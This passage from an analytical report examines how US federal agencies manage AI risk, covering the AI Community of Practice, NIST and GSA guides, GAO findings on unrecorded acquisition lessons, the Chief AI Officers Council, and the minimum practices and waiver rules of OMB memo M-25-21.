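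Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that existing privacy policy can prohibit sharing information with other agencies, and that this can prevent effective collaboration on the risks of generative AI. If so, a community of practice cannot solve the whole problem, because the staff with the most useful test results may not be allowed to share them.

GAO also asked the agencies what had informed their policies on generative AI. Their answers included NIST's risk management framework, GAO's accountability framework, OMB's 2024 memo, Executive Order 14110 and two statutes. GAO's review does not mention the AI Community of Practice. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (GAO, 2025) lists ten oversight and advisory groups, including GSA's AI Center of Excellence but not the Community of Practice.

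This omission is only weak evidence that the network has little influence. An official who credits the NIST framework may have first heard of it at a community meeting, and people tend to cite documents when auditors ask about policy. GAO also chose agencies already known to use generative AI, so the results may not hold for small agencies that are just starting and might rely on the network more. The review relied largely on what officials told GAO, without checking whether the policies they described had changed any particular system.

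### The case for the network and the reply to it

One argument for the network is its speed. It was already meeting more than four years before OMB issued its first list of safeguards in March 2024, and it released its governance toolkit in 2023. It also appears inexpensive, although GSA has not given a figure for its cost, because universities taught the training, members with other jobs led the working groups, and most meetings are video calls.

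The community also reaches contracting officers and data analysts, who may never read an OMB memo because OMB addresses its memos to the heads of agencies. Thousands of such people have heard a law professor or a computer scientist explain what can go wrong with AI. State and local employees, over whom OMB has no authority, can join too. The network has continued through two changes of president, while the executive order and the memo that set out the government's AI safeguards each lasted less than two years.

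Freeman and colleagues add that the network surveyed federal AI practitioners and that the results informed policies including "the AI Executive Order", evidently Executive Order 14110. If so, staff influenced the people who write the rules, which could matter more than any webinar. Freeman and colleagues do not say which provisions the survey affected.

However, nearly all of this evidence concerns reach. A network can have 12,000 members and satisfied audiences without changing how well agencies test their systems. There is also some evidence that a central aim from 2019, sharing lessons learned, remains unmet. According to HSToday's summary of the GAO report, agencies that GAO later spoke to did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI.

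The reply does not prove that the network failed, since nobody seems to have checked whether it changed practice. GSA could easily find out. It has members' email addresses, so six months after a course on testing it could ask attendees whether they had tested a system since, what they found, and whether their agency acted on the results. It could ask the same questions of people who registered but did not attend. The comparison would be rough, but it would measure changes in practice better than satisfaction scores do.

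## Playbooks, templates and shared lessons

Members of the AI Community of Practice learn from one another when they meet or write. Written guides can also reach analysts who have never joined the network, even after the guides' authors have left government. Agencies have had written guidance on managing AI since at least 2021, when GAO published an accountability framework. In April 2025 OMB told GSA to build an online library where agencies could share what they learn from buying AI.

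### How a lesson travels on paper

The department that learned to test face matching on dark or blurred photographs could share its method in writing. An analyst would have to record which photographs she used, how often the tool was wrong and what the department did about it. This would take time and require a manager willing to tolerate a written record of failures. GSA or NIST would then combine her notes with others into a guide, and would need enough of them to tell a common problem from one specific to a single product.

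Someone in a second department has to find the guide while he can still act on it, ideally before his department signs a contract. He then has to adapt the method because his photographs and officers differ from hers. NIST officials said that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet because AI services vary so much, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how agencies buy AI. Once he has a result, someone with authority has to be willing to delay or drop the tool because of it.

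A lesson from one agency must be recorded, compiled, found, and adapted before it changes anything in a second agency, and some lessons are lost at each stage. If half survived each stage, a figure invented for illustration, only one in sixteen would change anything in the second agency. Good work at the later stages can't make up for a failure at the start, because GSA can't build a library of lessons that nobody recorded.

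### What the main documents tell a reader to do

The most general of the guides is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released on January 26, 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a face-matching tool, governing means deciding who may approve it and who is responsible for its mistakes. Mapping means writing down who will use it, on whom, and what a false match could lead to. Measuring means testing the tool on an ongoing basis, and managing means fixing, restricting or dropping it based on the results.

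NIST lists the outcomes that an organization should reach under each function, and a companion playbook suggests ways to reach them. For each outcome, the playbook gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the organization's records, and further reading. One outcome, on testing in realistic conditions, has nine suggested actions, in no order of priority. NIST says that all the suggestions are voluntary and that organizations can use as many or as few as they like. It also says that anyone may copy parts of the playbook into their own internal guidance. This freedom makes the playbook easy to adopt, but it also makes its use hard to audit, because two agencies can both truthfully report using it while having almost no practices in common.

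GSA's June 2022 *AI Guide for Government* covers building, investing in and evaluating AI within an agency. According to GAO, it stresses that lessons learned can improve results and help less experienced staff.

After running three pilot projects, the Department of Homeland Security drew on its own experience to publish a playbook on generative AI for other public agencies in January 2025. The playbook covers choosing a use that serves the agency's mission, winning support inside the agency, measuring results and collecting feedback from users. One of the pilots, at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), helped communities draft plans for reducing damage from disasters. FEMA staff later told GAO that, because they were short of time, they bought the tool through an existing contract that did not let them require the vendor to test it after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by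 February 2026. An agency planning a similar purchase would want to know about the contract's limits as well as the playbook's advice on measurement.

Agencies answer the questions in OMB's templates in their AI strategies and in their plans for complying with M-25-21. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), for example, has a section on the agency's "path to maturity" in AI and describes USAi, a platform GSA launched so that agencies can try out AI tools securely. In its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, GSA promised a new directive by December 29, 2025, with procedures for assessing, buying, using and monitoring AI.

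A template makes agencies' plans easier to compare and forces somebody in each agency to think about the question, but a blank form doesn't include lessons from any agency's experience. Another agency that reads GSA's answers will learn what GSA intends to do, and much less about what GSA tried that didn't work, so the answers are mostly evidence of adoption on paper.

Some guides take years to appear. In June 2022 the Department of Defense assigned its AI office to develop a toolkit for buying AI, with standard contract clauses on testing and performance monitoring. According to GAO, the department was reportedly still developing it in September 2025.

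### Following one action through a real system

*Measure*, the part of NIST's playbook on testing, suggests measuring a system before deployment in conditions similar to those it will face, and documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. Both suggestions apply to a FEMA tool that analyzed aerial images after a disaster and identified damaged buildings.

Staff following these suggestions would first write down where FEMA expects to use the tool, including the regions and kinds of housing. They would then collect images of past disasters in such places and the findings of inspectors who visited the buildings. They would withhold this test set from the vendor, as OMB also recommends, so that the vendor could not tune the tool to it.

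Suppose the inspectors had found damage to 100 ordinary houses and 50 mobile homes, and the tool had detected 90 of the houses and 25 of the mobile homes. It would have found 90% of the damaged houses but only 50% of the damaged mobile homes. Someone who saw only the overall rate, 115 of 150 damaged buildings or 77%, might think the tool was good enough to deploy.

These figures are invented, but FEMA had a similar problem. Its officials found that the model had trouble distinguishing between types of dwellings, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. NIST suggests reporting results separately for groups such as regions, setting acceptable limits on errors in advance, and having people review cases where the output may be unreliable. In the invented example, FEMA could send inspectors to every mobile-home park whatever the tool reported.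 Staff would repeat the comparison after later disasters to check for "drift", a change in performance as conditions change. Under the manage function, NIST then asks for a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it.

NIST doesn't say whether finding half of the damaged mobile homes is acceptable. A framework for every industry could hardly set that number, but this means an agency with little experience gets the least help with the hardest decision, which is how much error to accept.

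FEMA's staff noticed the weakness and told the vendor about it, but GAO found that they did not document what they had said. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. Colleagues elsewhere in the country who used the same contract might never have heard about the problem. In February 2026 Homeland Security officials reported that FEMA had retired this tool too.

### Speed: guides against rules

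The record on generative AI does not clearly show that voluntary guides appear sooner than rules, though they ought to, because nobody has to enforce them. The table counts months from the public release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a rough starting point because agencies began using such tools at different times.

| Document | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Binding on agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
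| NIST's general AI framework | January 2023 | 2 | No |
| OMB memo M-24-10, on risky AI of any kind | March 2024 | 16 | Yes |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | 20 | No |
| Homeland Security's generative AI playbook | January 2025 | 25 | No |
| OMB memo M-25-21, requiring each agency to write a generative AI policy | April 2025 | 28 | Yes |
| Deadline for those policies | December 2025 | 37 | Yes |

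NIST's general framework was available almost at once, but NIST had written it before most agencies had seen a modern chatbot. The Generative AI Profile, which extended the framework to large language models, came out on July 26, 2024, according to the security company NordLayer. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed exactly 270 days earlier, required NIST to write the profile within 270 days, but following it was voluntary.

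GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reports that M-25-21 gave agencies the same number of days to write their own generative AI policies. GAO's comparison of agency inventories showed that agencies were already using the technology widely by then.

AI agents are newer, and there is less to compare. Commercial agents spread from late 2024, and GAO published a short explainer on them in September 2025. In January 2026 NIST was still giving updates on its planned security controls for AI systems, which are to cover agents. OMB said in April 2025 that it would write playbooks for particular types of AI. It gave biometrics, specialized computing infrastructure and generative AI as examples, but didn't mention agents.

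OMB's main safeguards have an advantage over guides to particular techniques because they depend on what an agency uses AI for. M-25-21 covers an agent whose output largely decides a benefits claim, even if the memo was written without such agents in mind. Those guides need rewriting each time the technology changes, and the rewriting can stall. NIST planned to update its playbook about twice a year. It is now revising the framework itself and says the playbook will follow.

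A rule can also arrive before anyone knows how to carry it out well. OMB has required agencies to monitor their riskier AI since M-24-10. Two years after that memo, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, recorded practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI after deployment. The open questions NIST (2026) listed when it announced the report included how often to monitor a system and whether the frequency should depend on its risk. Without that guidance, agencies could have believed they were meeting OMB's requirement whether they monitored a high-impact system every day or once a year.

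### A library that depends on its contributors

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) gave GSA 200 days, until October 20, 2025, to develop an online repository. Only federal executive branch agencies can use it. OMB suggested that agencies contribute standard contract clauses, negotiated prices for common AI systems, and good ways to write requirements for documentation and testing.

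Contract clauses matter for risk management because agencies buy much of their AI. If the contract gives an agency no right to test the system or see the data, its staff may be unable to do what a playbook recommends. FEMA's imagery team, for example, could not share the model's outputs with other federal and state partners, because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

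In its memo, OMB wrote that GSA "will develop" the repository but that agencies "should contribute" to it. OMB also gave agencies 270 days to bring their buying procedures into line with the memo. At a minimum, officials had to be able to review planned AI purchases, convene a team from several disciplines and use suitable terms on intellectual property. The minimum changes did not include recording lessons, so an agency could make them all on time without having anything to contribute.

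GAO audited how ready agencies were from October 2024 to April 2026. It examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at Homeland Security and Defense, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, interviewed the officials involved and read the departments' AI policies. They also interviewed Department of Commerce officials, mainly about government-wide work.

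GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so its results can't be generalized to other purchases. The cases show how agencies lose lessons, but not how often. GAO picked Homeland Security and Defense partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so it is less likely to have chosen the least organized departments.

None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record lessons from AI purchases, though some of their policies described the practice as valuable. Officials told GAO that, because they had no such requirement, they did not record lessons systematically and were not prepared to share them through the repository. This explanation is plausible, though it also suits the officials who gave it. Lack of time and reluctance to write up disappointing purchases may also have contributed.

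GAO checked the policies in force in September 2025, before the repository was due and three months before the deadline for updating procedures. This timing partly excuses the agencies, which had not missed a deadline and had not been required to record lessons. But some of the contracts were seven years old by then, and the four departments had not routinely recorded lessons from them.

Officials from every selected agency, including GSA, said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that lessons from other federal buyers and contract terms that agencies had already vetted would have helped. GSA published its guide in 2022 and runs the Community of Practice, whose monthly meetings cover topics such as federal guidance on acquiring AI, according to GAO. Some of the contracts are older than the guide or the network, and officials may have forgotten useful webinars. Still, this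 is the most direct evidence so far that neither the guide nor the network had given these buyers what they needed.

The programs did learn from their own experience. Officials on Maven, a military program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, found that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable. They wrote more precise requirements into later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before buying more. The Army rejected a proposal that would have cost about $300,000 a year in licensing fees for each of its new combat vehicles, or more than $500 million a year in total. That figure would be useful to another department negotiating with an AI vendor. By publishing both cases in a report, GAO collected some of the lessons that the agencies had not collected themselves.

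### SoKat

VA's SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine is GAO's clearest example of a lost lesson. The software used natural language processing to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses so that crisis responders could be alerted. VA considered products from GSA's list of pre-approved vendors and elsewhere, then contracted with a single company to develop the tool.

VA retired the tool in January 2023, before it entered production, because officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. This was successful risk management at the fourth level of adoption, since staff compared the tool with the alternatives and acted on what they found. NIST released its framework that same month, so staff are very unlikely to have learned this practice from it.

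The officials told GAO that they did not document any lessons. A useful record might have run to two pages. It would have listed the existing tools VA used for comparison, with how many at-risk veterans each one identified, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. It would also have given the cost and the improvement needed to justify it. Before signing a contract, the next team could then have asked a vendor to beat the existing tools on the same survey responses.

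VA had several other AI acquisitions related to suicide prevention, and GAO considers the missing record a missed opportunity for them. GAO does not show that any of them repeated a mistake, so the effect of the omission is unknown. But if teams working on the same problem in one department did not reliably share lessons, those lessons were unlikely to reach another department through a library. GSA's guide began recommending the use of lessons learned seven months before VA retired SoKat.

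### Making collection compulsory

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require officials to collect lessons systematically, including good contract clauses, and submit them to the GSA repository. It made no recommendation to OMB, so OMB's wording would remain "should" and the requirement would come from each agency's own rules.

All four agencies agreed, but their replies, which appear in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, differ a good deal in detail:

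- **Veterans Affairs** promised to specify what information staff must upload to the repository and when, with a target date of August 1, 2026.
- **Homeland Security** said it would add a section on collecting lessons to its guide for buying AI by July 31, 2026. It would share them with other agencies "as appropriate", which is weaker than what GAO had asked for.
- **GSA**, which manages the repository, wrote that it "has a plan", without describing it.
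- **Defense** agreed in a single sentence and gave no date.

A requirement would deal with the failure that GAO found, because staff who must write something down usually will, but it would not guarantee that they write anything useful. An official could enter "define requirements clearly" and move on, which would be decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. GSA could make this harder by asking for specifics, such as what the agency tested, what it compared the tool with, what it found and what it then decided. Somebody at GSA would also have to read the entries and turn the good ones into guidance that a busy contracting officer could find.

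GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in late April 2026, but it had published them only two weeks earlier. The target dates that Homeland Security and VA set have since passed, and there seems to be no public confirmation that either department met its date. The precedent is not encouraging, since agencies had carried out few of GAO's earlier AI recommendations by mid-2025. Homeland Security also had 507 open GAO recommendations on all subjects in July 2026, 39 of which GAO had marked as priorities, according to Edwards (2026), in *GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations*.

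## The Chief AI Officers Council

A guide changes how an agency works only if someone there can make staff use it, and for AI that is usually the chief AI officer. The chief AI officers of the largest agencies meet in the Chief AI Officers Council, which combines the voluntary and binding channels. Members can learn from each other as peers, and OMB, which convenes and chairs the council, writes the memos that bind their agencies.

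### Who has a seat and what the council can do

In M-25-21, Vought gave council seats to the chief AI officers of the 24 agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, and to representatives of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The OMB director, or a senior OMB official the director picks, chairs the council and can add other agencies.

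In practice the chair was Gregory Barbaccia. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* page lists the chair as the federal chief information officer, while its *Leadership & Members* page lists the Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. Barbaccia held both titles. He began using the second one himself in the summer of 2025, according to FedScoop's *The US government has its first federal chief AI officer*, and OMB then confirmed it to the news site MeriTalk.

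In July 2026 the council listed 21 member agencies, all covered by the act. The list omitted the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration, although M-25-21 entitles both to a seat. The list may be incomplete, but Social Security's absence from the council would matter because the agency decides a great many benefit claims.

M-25-21 gives the council three jobs:

- to coordinate how agencies develop and use AI, which includes helping them comply with the memo
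- to develop and promote shared templates, technical resources and good examples
- to advance the principles for trustworthy AI in Executive Order 13960

The council's website mentions only the first two explicitly.

The memo gives the council no power to issue orders, approve a system or penalize an agency. If the members agreed on a common test for face-matching tools, each could still ignore it unless OMB required it in a memo. Because the chair works for OMB, members have more reason to take a suggestion from the council seriously than one from GSA's staff-level network. They can also tell OMB which requirements are unworkable before it issues the next memo.

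### From the council to a project team

Suppose the council produced a form for recording how often a face-matching tool fails on dark or blurred photographs. A council member would take the form to the AI governance board that M-25-21 requires at each large agency. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must also include representatives of the offices responsible for IT, cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights, among others.

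If the board liked the form, the chief AI officer could add it to the agency's process for reviewing high-impact AI, which must include an independent review before anyone accepts the risk. The memo tells agency heads to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept that risk. A program manager would therefore have to fill in the form before officers could use the tool.

The weak point is that the board can decide its existing paperwork is good enough. But once a form is part of the review, a manager can't easily skip it. The AI Community of Practice has no comparable way to add a form to an agency's procedures.

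Some evidence suggests that shared templates do reach agencies. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study done with a federal advisory agency, examined the 42 plans for complying with M-24-10 that agencies had published by October 2024. The researchers inferred the contents of OMB's template from sentences that recurred in several plans. The template had clearly reached many agencies, and some had copied parts of it word for word. OMB supplied the template, but the council's part in writing it is unclear.

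The same plans suggest some voluntary spread. M-24-10 required only the 24 large agencies to set up a governance body, but 37 plans mentioned one, so 13 agencies were doing this without being required to, some by reusing an existing body. Only 14 of the 42 plans explained how the body would achieve its aims, so this adoption is mostly on paper.

### Two versions of the council

President Biden created the first council through Executive Order 14110, which gave OMB 60 days to convene it. *The road ahead for your agency's Chief A-I Officer* (Fed Gov Today, 2024) described the council in late June 2024 as just over six months old, so it probably began in December 2023. Its formal members were the heads of the large agencies, but chief AI officers or other officials did the work.

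The council lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. M-25-21 gave OMB 90 days, until early July 2025, to convene a council with almost the same task. Brookings counted the council among the structures the new administration had kept. But the second council is based on an OMB memo instead of an executive order, and will expire in April 2030 unless the OMB director extends it.

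The second council guarantees seats only to the large agencies and the two White House and intelligence offices, although every agency must name a chief AI officer. By October 2024, 80 agencies and bureaus had publicly named one, so most officers have no guaranteed seat. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, isn't on the council's list, and its officer is also its acting chief information officer and chief data officer, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Small agencies probably need other agencies' expertise the most, but they can join only if the chair invites them.

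### From managing risk to promoting adoption

The officer's job changed along with the council. Wang and colleagues summarize the officer's main focus under M-24-10 as coordination, innovation and risk management. Under M-25-21, chief AI officers "will promote AI innovation, adoption, and governance" and, according to the overview of the memo, are there to "champion their agency's AI goals".

When OMB released the memo, Barbaccia said in a statement from the White House (2025) that a "widening gap" in adopting AI was largely due to "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing. In the same statement, the White House promised strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

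The detailed duties changed less than the language. The officer must still set up processes to identify high-impact AI, monitor its performance and arrange independent reviews. The seniority requirement weakened for smaller agencies, whose officers can now be one civil service grade more junior (GS-14 instead of GS-15).

Denford, Dawson and Desouza compared the two councils in a Brookings analysis of June 2026, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. They call the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance". In their view, risk management used to be central and is now a guardrail around a plan to deploy AI quickly. They expect agencies to judge chief AI officers more by the systems they put into operation, and lawyers and oversight staff to have less influence over the pace of deployment. They list faster adoption in agencies that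 are ready for it as a benefit, and a growing gap between those agencies and the rest as a risk.

The evidence consists of executive orders and OMB memos, the membership of the two councils, and federal spending on AI contracts. The documents support the claimed change of emphasis well, since it appears in their text. The spending figures are less useful for judging the council because they provide little evidence of how a civilian department manages risk. Money committed to AI contracts rose from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, but the Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of the $91.8 billion that current contracts could eventually be worth.

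The evidence on membership is even weaker. Denford and colleagues used a commercial directory of officials to identify 17 Biden-era members and nine Trump-era members. They report that 89% of the Trump-era group had their previous job in government, compared with 19% of the Biden-era group. But they coded Biden-era members by the job they held before joining and Trump-era members by their current job. Anyone on the council now almost certainly works for the government, so the Trump-era figure would be high whatever jobs members held before. The 19% is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues, who found in October 2024 that only one agency, the Justice Department, had brought in an officer from outside government.

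The two lists of names also have problems. Christopher Alvares has been the Agriculture Department's chief AI officer since 2023, according to GovCIO Media, but Denford and colleagues count him only as a Trump-era member. They count Mangala Kuppa, the Labor Department's current officer, only as a Biden-era member. They include Jonathan Mayer among their nine Trump-era members, though he left the Justice Department post in early 2025, months before the second council was due to meet. The change in wording is well documented, but these data can't show whether the kind of people on the council changed.

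Some critics had doubts about the role before the change of administration. Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL, warned in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that unless agencies empower these officers with staff, tools and authority, "they can just be for show". Petrosyan and Akinwumi (2024), in *From Policy to Practice*, written for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, recommended more openness about who the officers are, benchmarks for the job, and priority for civil and human rights. M-25-21 requires that officers have "the necessary authority", but it leaves each agency to decide what that means.

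### Missing from GAO's list

In a September 2025 report, GAO counted 94 AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. One of them required OMB to convene the Chief AI Officers Council by July 2025, but the council isn't among the ten oversight and advisory groups GAO lists in the same report.

GAO doesn't explain the omission. The reason is probably that it looked for groups mainly in laws and executive orders, and by then the council's only basis was an OMB memo. Timing may also have contributed, because GAO's list of requirements was current as of July 2025, the month the council was due. OMB could have told the auditors whether the council was meeting, but it declined to meet with them. OSTP, which has a seat on the council, sent comments, but the published list still omitted the council.

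Most of the ten groups coordinate research or advise the president, but one, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, has a job much like the council's. The subcommittee, which dates from 2016, is supposed to help agencies share knowledge and best practices about AI and to report each year on the government's unclassified AI applications. M-25-21 calls the council the "primary" body for coordinating agencies' AI work but does not say how it should divide that work with the subcommittee.

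President Trump has since added a "Super Intelligence Force" to advise on the government's AI strategy. GovCIO Media names four of its members, and neither the OMB director nor the federal chief information officer is among them.

### Officers with other jobs, and posts without officers

Of the 80 chief AI officers whom Wang and colleagues identified in October 2024, 71 (89%) had another senior job, most often as their agency's chief information officer or chief data officer. Agencies told the researchers that this was practical because an insider already knows the systems and the people, and that a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies, who also had to answer questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press, saw the benefits of a dedicated post.

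Funding was also short. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, the agencies that did make a request asked for an average of $270,000 to run the officer's operations, enough for perhaps one or two staff. One officer, speaking anonymously, felt that the council itself knew too little about AI. This is a single opinion, but only a minority of the 80 officers seem to have worked in AI-focused jobs outside government.

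By October 2026 it had become hard to tell who held some of the chief AI officer posts. GovCIO Media's roster covers 21 of the 24 large agencies.

| Status of the chief AI officer, October 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Named officer | Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, GSA, Labor, Treasury |
| Acting officer | Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
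| Sources disagree | Interior, Office of Personnel Management |
| Unknown | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security |

An "unknown" post may not be vacant. At Homeland Security the acting chief information officer may also be doing the AI job, and Energy has a deputy chief AI officer. Agencies must notify OMB within 30 days when the post changes hands or falls vacant, so OMB should know who holds each post even if the public doesn't. Still, in October 2024 all 24 large agencies had publicly named an officer. Two of the five unknowns, Justice and Homeland Security, run large law enforcement agencies, where the hardest cases of high-impact AI are likely to arise. If either has no officer, nobody there can sign waivers, because officers can't delegate that task.

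The officers are becoming harder to track because their titles are changing. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that an internal State Department cable extended the "super intelligence" wording to official titles. Health and Human Services, NASA and the Treasury already have "super intelligence" officers.

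Turnover among chief AI officers has been high for such a new job. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) covers 27 former officers and finds that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. Homeland Security's last confirmed officer served for about 17 months, and an acting officer at the National Science Foundation served for nine. In July 2026 the council's chair was preparing to leave, according to *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His departure would leave OMB with three roles to fill: federal chief information officer, federal chief AI officer and council chair. Officers who serve only nine months have little time to build the familiarity that Snyder and Briggs saw in federal networks.

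In July 2026, the council's pages named the member agencies but not their officers, and had no agendas, minutes or templates. Outsiders couldn't easily tell how often the council met or which agencies had used anything it produced. In June 2026, almost a year after the deadline for convening the council, Denford and colleagues described it as still in the early stages of organizing itself.

Officers may speak more frankly in closed meetings, which is a reason for some secrecy. OMB could keep those conversations private and still publish the templates, with dates and the names of the agencies that adopted them. Without that information, the public cannot tell from the record whether the council is spreading good practice widely or hardly at all.

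### The bill that would have put the council into law

In June 2024 Representatives Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8756, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2024). It would have given the council a firmer basis by writing it, along with the chief AI officers, into statute. The OMB director would have remained chair, and a majority of members would have nominated a cochair.

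The bill gave the council a stronger role than either administration did. The council would have overseen agencies' compliance with government-wide AI rules, reviewed deployed systems for potential harm, and helped OMB write guidance on uses of AI that the government should avoid altogether. Members could have examined a face-matching tool already in use, though the bill gave them no explicit power to demand records or switch the tool off. GAO would have had to report within two years on how effective the chief AI officers were, providing evidence that is now missing.

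The bill would have done less about officers with several jobs. Agencies would have chosen a full-time employee where practicable, but that employee could have had other duties, which the agency would only have had to describe to Congress. The statute would also have lapsed 90 days after a final OMB directive due within five years.

The House referred the bill to two committees, and the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it. The current council still has no statutory basis, so OMB could end it before 2030 by issuing a new memo.

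## What the binding rules require and who enforces them

M-25-21, the memo that created the current council, also requires agencies to apply safeguards to their riskiest AI. An agency first identifies its AI uses and decides which are high-impact. It then applies seven minimum practices to those uses. If a use falls short, the agency must obtain a waiver or stop it.

For example, suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a month and buys software that compares each one with the eligibility rules and flags those that look ineligible. An examiner then reads the flagged claims and decides each one.

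### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

The office that bought the tool reports it for the inventory, and an official applies a two-part test. The AI's output must be a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must significantly affect one of the six kinds of interest Vought lists: civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect, so the label depends on whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the refusal.

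M-25-21 doesn't define "principal basis." In a footnote, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without being a principal basis for the decision. But under the memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency whose examiners review every flagged claim could therefore find support in the memo for classifying its AI as high-impact or not.

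Vought also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The benefits tool falls into one that covers decisions on critical federal benefits, continued eligibility and the detection of fraud. The seven practices are mandatory only for high-impact uses. To avoid the label, "an appropriate agency official" must explain in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time, and OMB can ask to see the explanation, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

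### The seven minimum practices

If the agency accepts the label, it must do the following.

1. Test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or data can send the tool queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment. This covers the tool's purpose and benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
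3. Monitor the tool after deployment. Staff must look for falling performance, security problems, possible violations of civil rights or privacy law, and changes in the data or the way people use the tool.
4. Train the people who use it. Examiners need periodic training on this particular tool, including how to interpret a flag and when to distrust one.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, and a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Here, the fail-safe might send every claim to an examiner if the tool started flagging far more claims than usual.
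6. Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency can extend its existing appeals process to cover decisions made with AI.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and take it into account. Vought suggests usability tests, surveys and public meetings, among other methods.

Four of the seven requirements have qualifiers. Monitoring applies "where feasible", the fail-safe "when practicable", and appeals and feedback when or where "appropriate". The memo sets no maximum error rate, so the official who signs the assessment decides whether the tool's errors are acceptable. If 9,000 of the 10,000 monthly claimants are eligible, and tests show that the tool flags 82% of ineligible claims and wrongly flags 2% of eligible ones, it would flag 820 ineligible claimants and 180 eligible ones each month. That means 18% of the people it flagged would be entitled to the benefit.

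### Waivers, pilots and shutdown

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks, then explain in writing how following the practice would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The benefits agency might argue, for instance, that suspending the tool for more testing would delay thousands of payments. The officer must reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly and certify every year that it is still valid.

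OMB requires agencies to report each waiver to it within 30 days, and to publish a summary with the justification, starting in April 2026. If an agency keeps an AI use out of its public inventory, it must still publish how many practices it has waived.

Agencies have different procedures for granting waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025). *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison of agency plans for the Federation of American Scientists, found that requests at GSA go to a senior board as well as the chief AI officer. The Department of Labor did not expect to grant any waivers.

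Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. Vought gives no figure for either limit, so the benefits agency could probably run its tool in one region for several months under this exemption.

An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply and has no waiver or exemption. The chief AI officer at Veterans Affairs can suspend or end such a use, according to National Law Review, and so can the chief information officer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

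FedScoop reported that few agencies had a waiver in use around the April 2026 deadline. One likely reason is that it is easier to declare an AI use "not high-impact". A waiver requires the chief AI officer's personal decision, a public justification and annual renewal, and it may lift only one practice. A less senior official can declare a use "not high-impact", which lifts all seven practices.

### From two risk categories to one

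OMB set minimum practices for two categories of AI in its earlier memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which officials cite as M-24-10. Nine practices applied to safety-impacting AI, which could endanger, for example, life, the environment or critical infrastructure. The same nine plus six more applied to rights-impacting AI, which affected a particular person's or organization's civil rights, opportunities or access to services.

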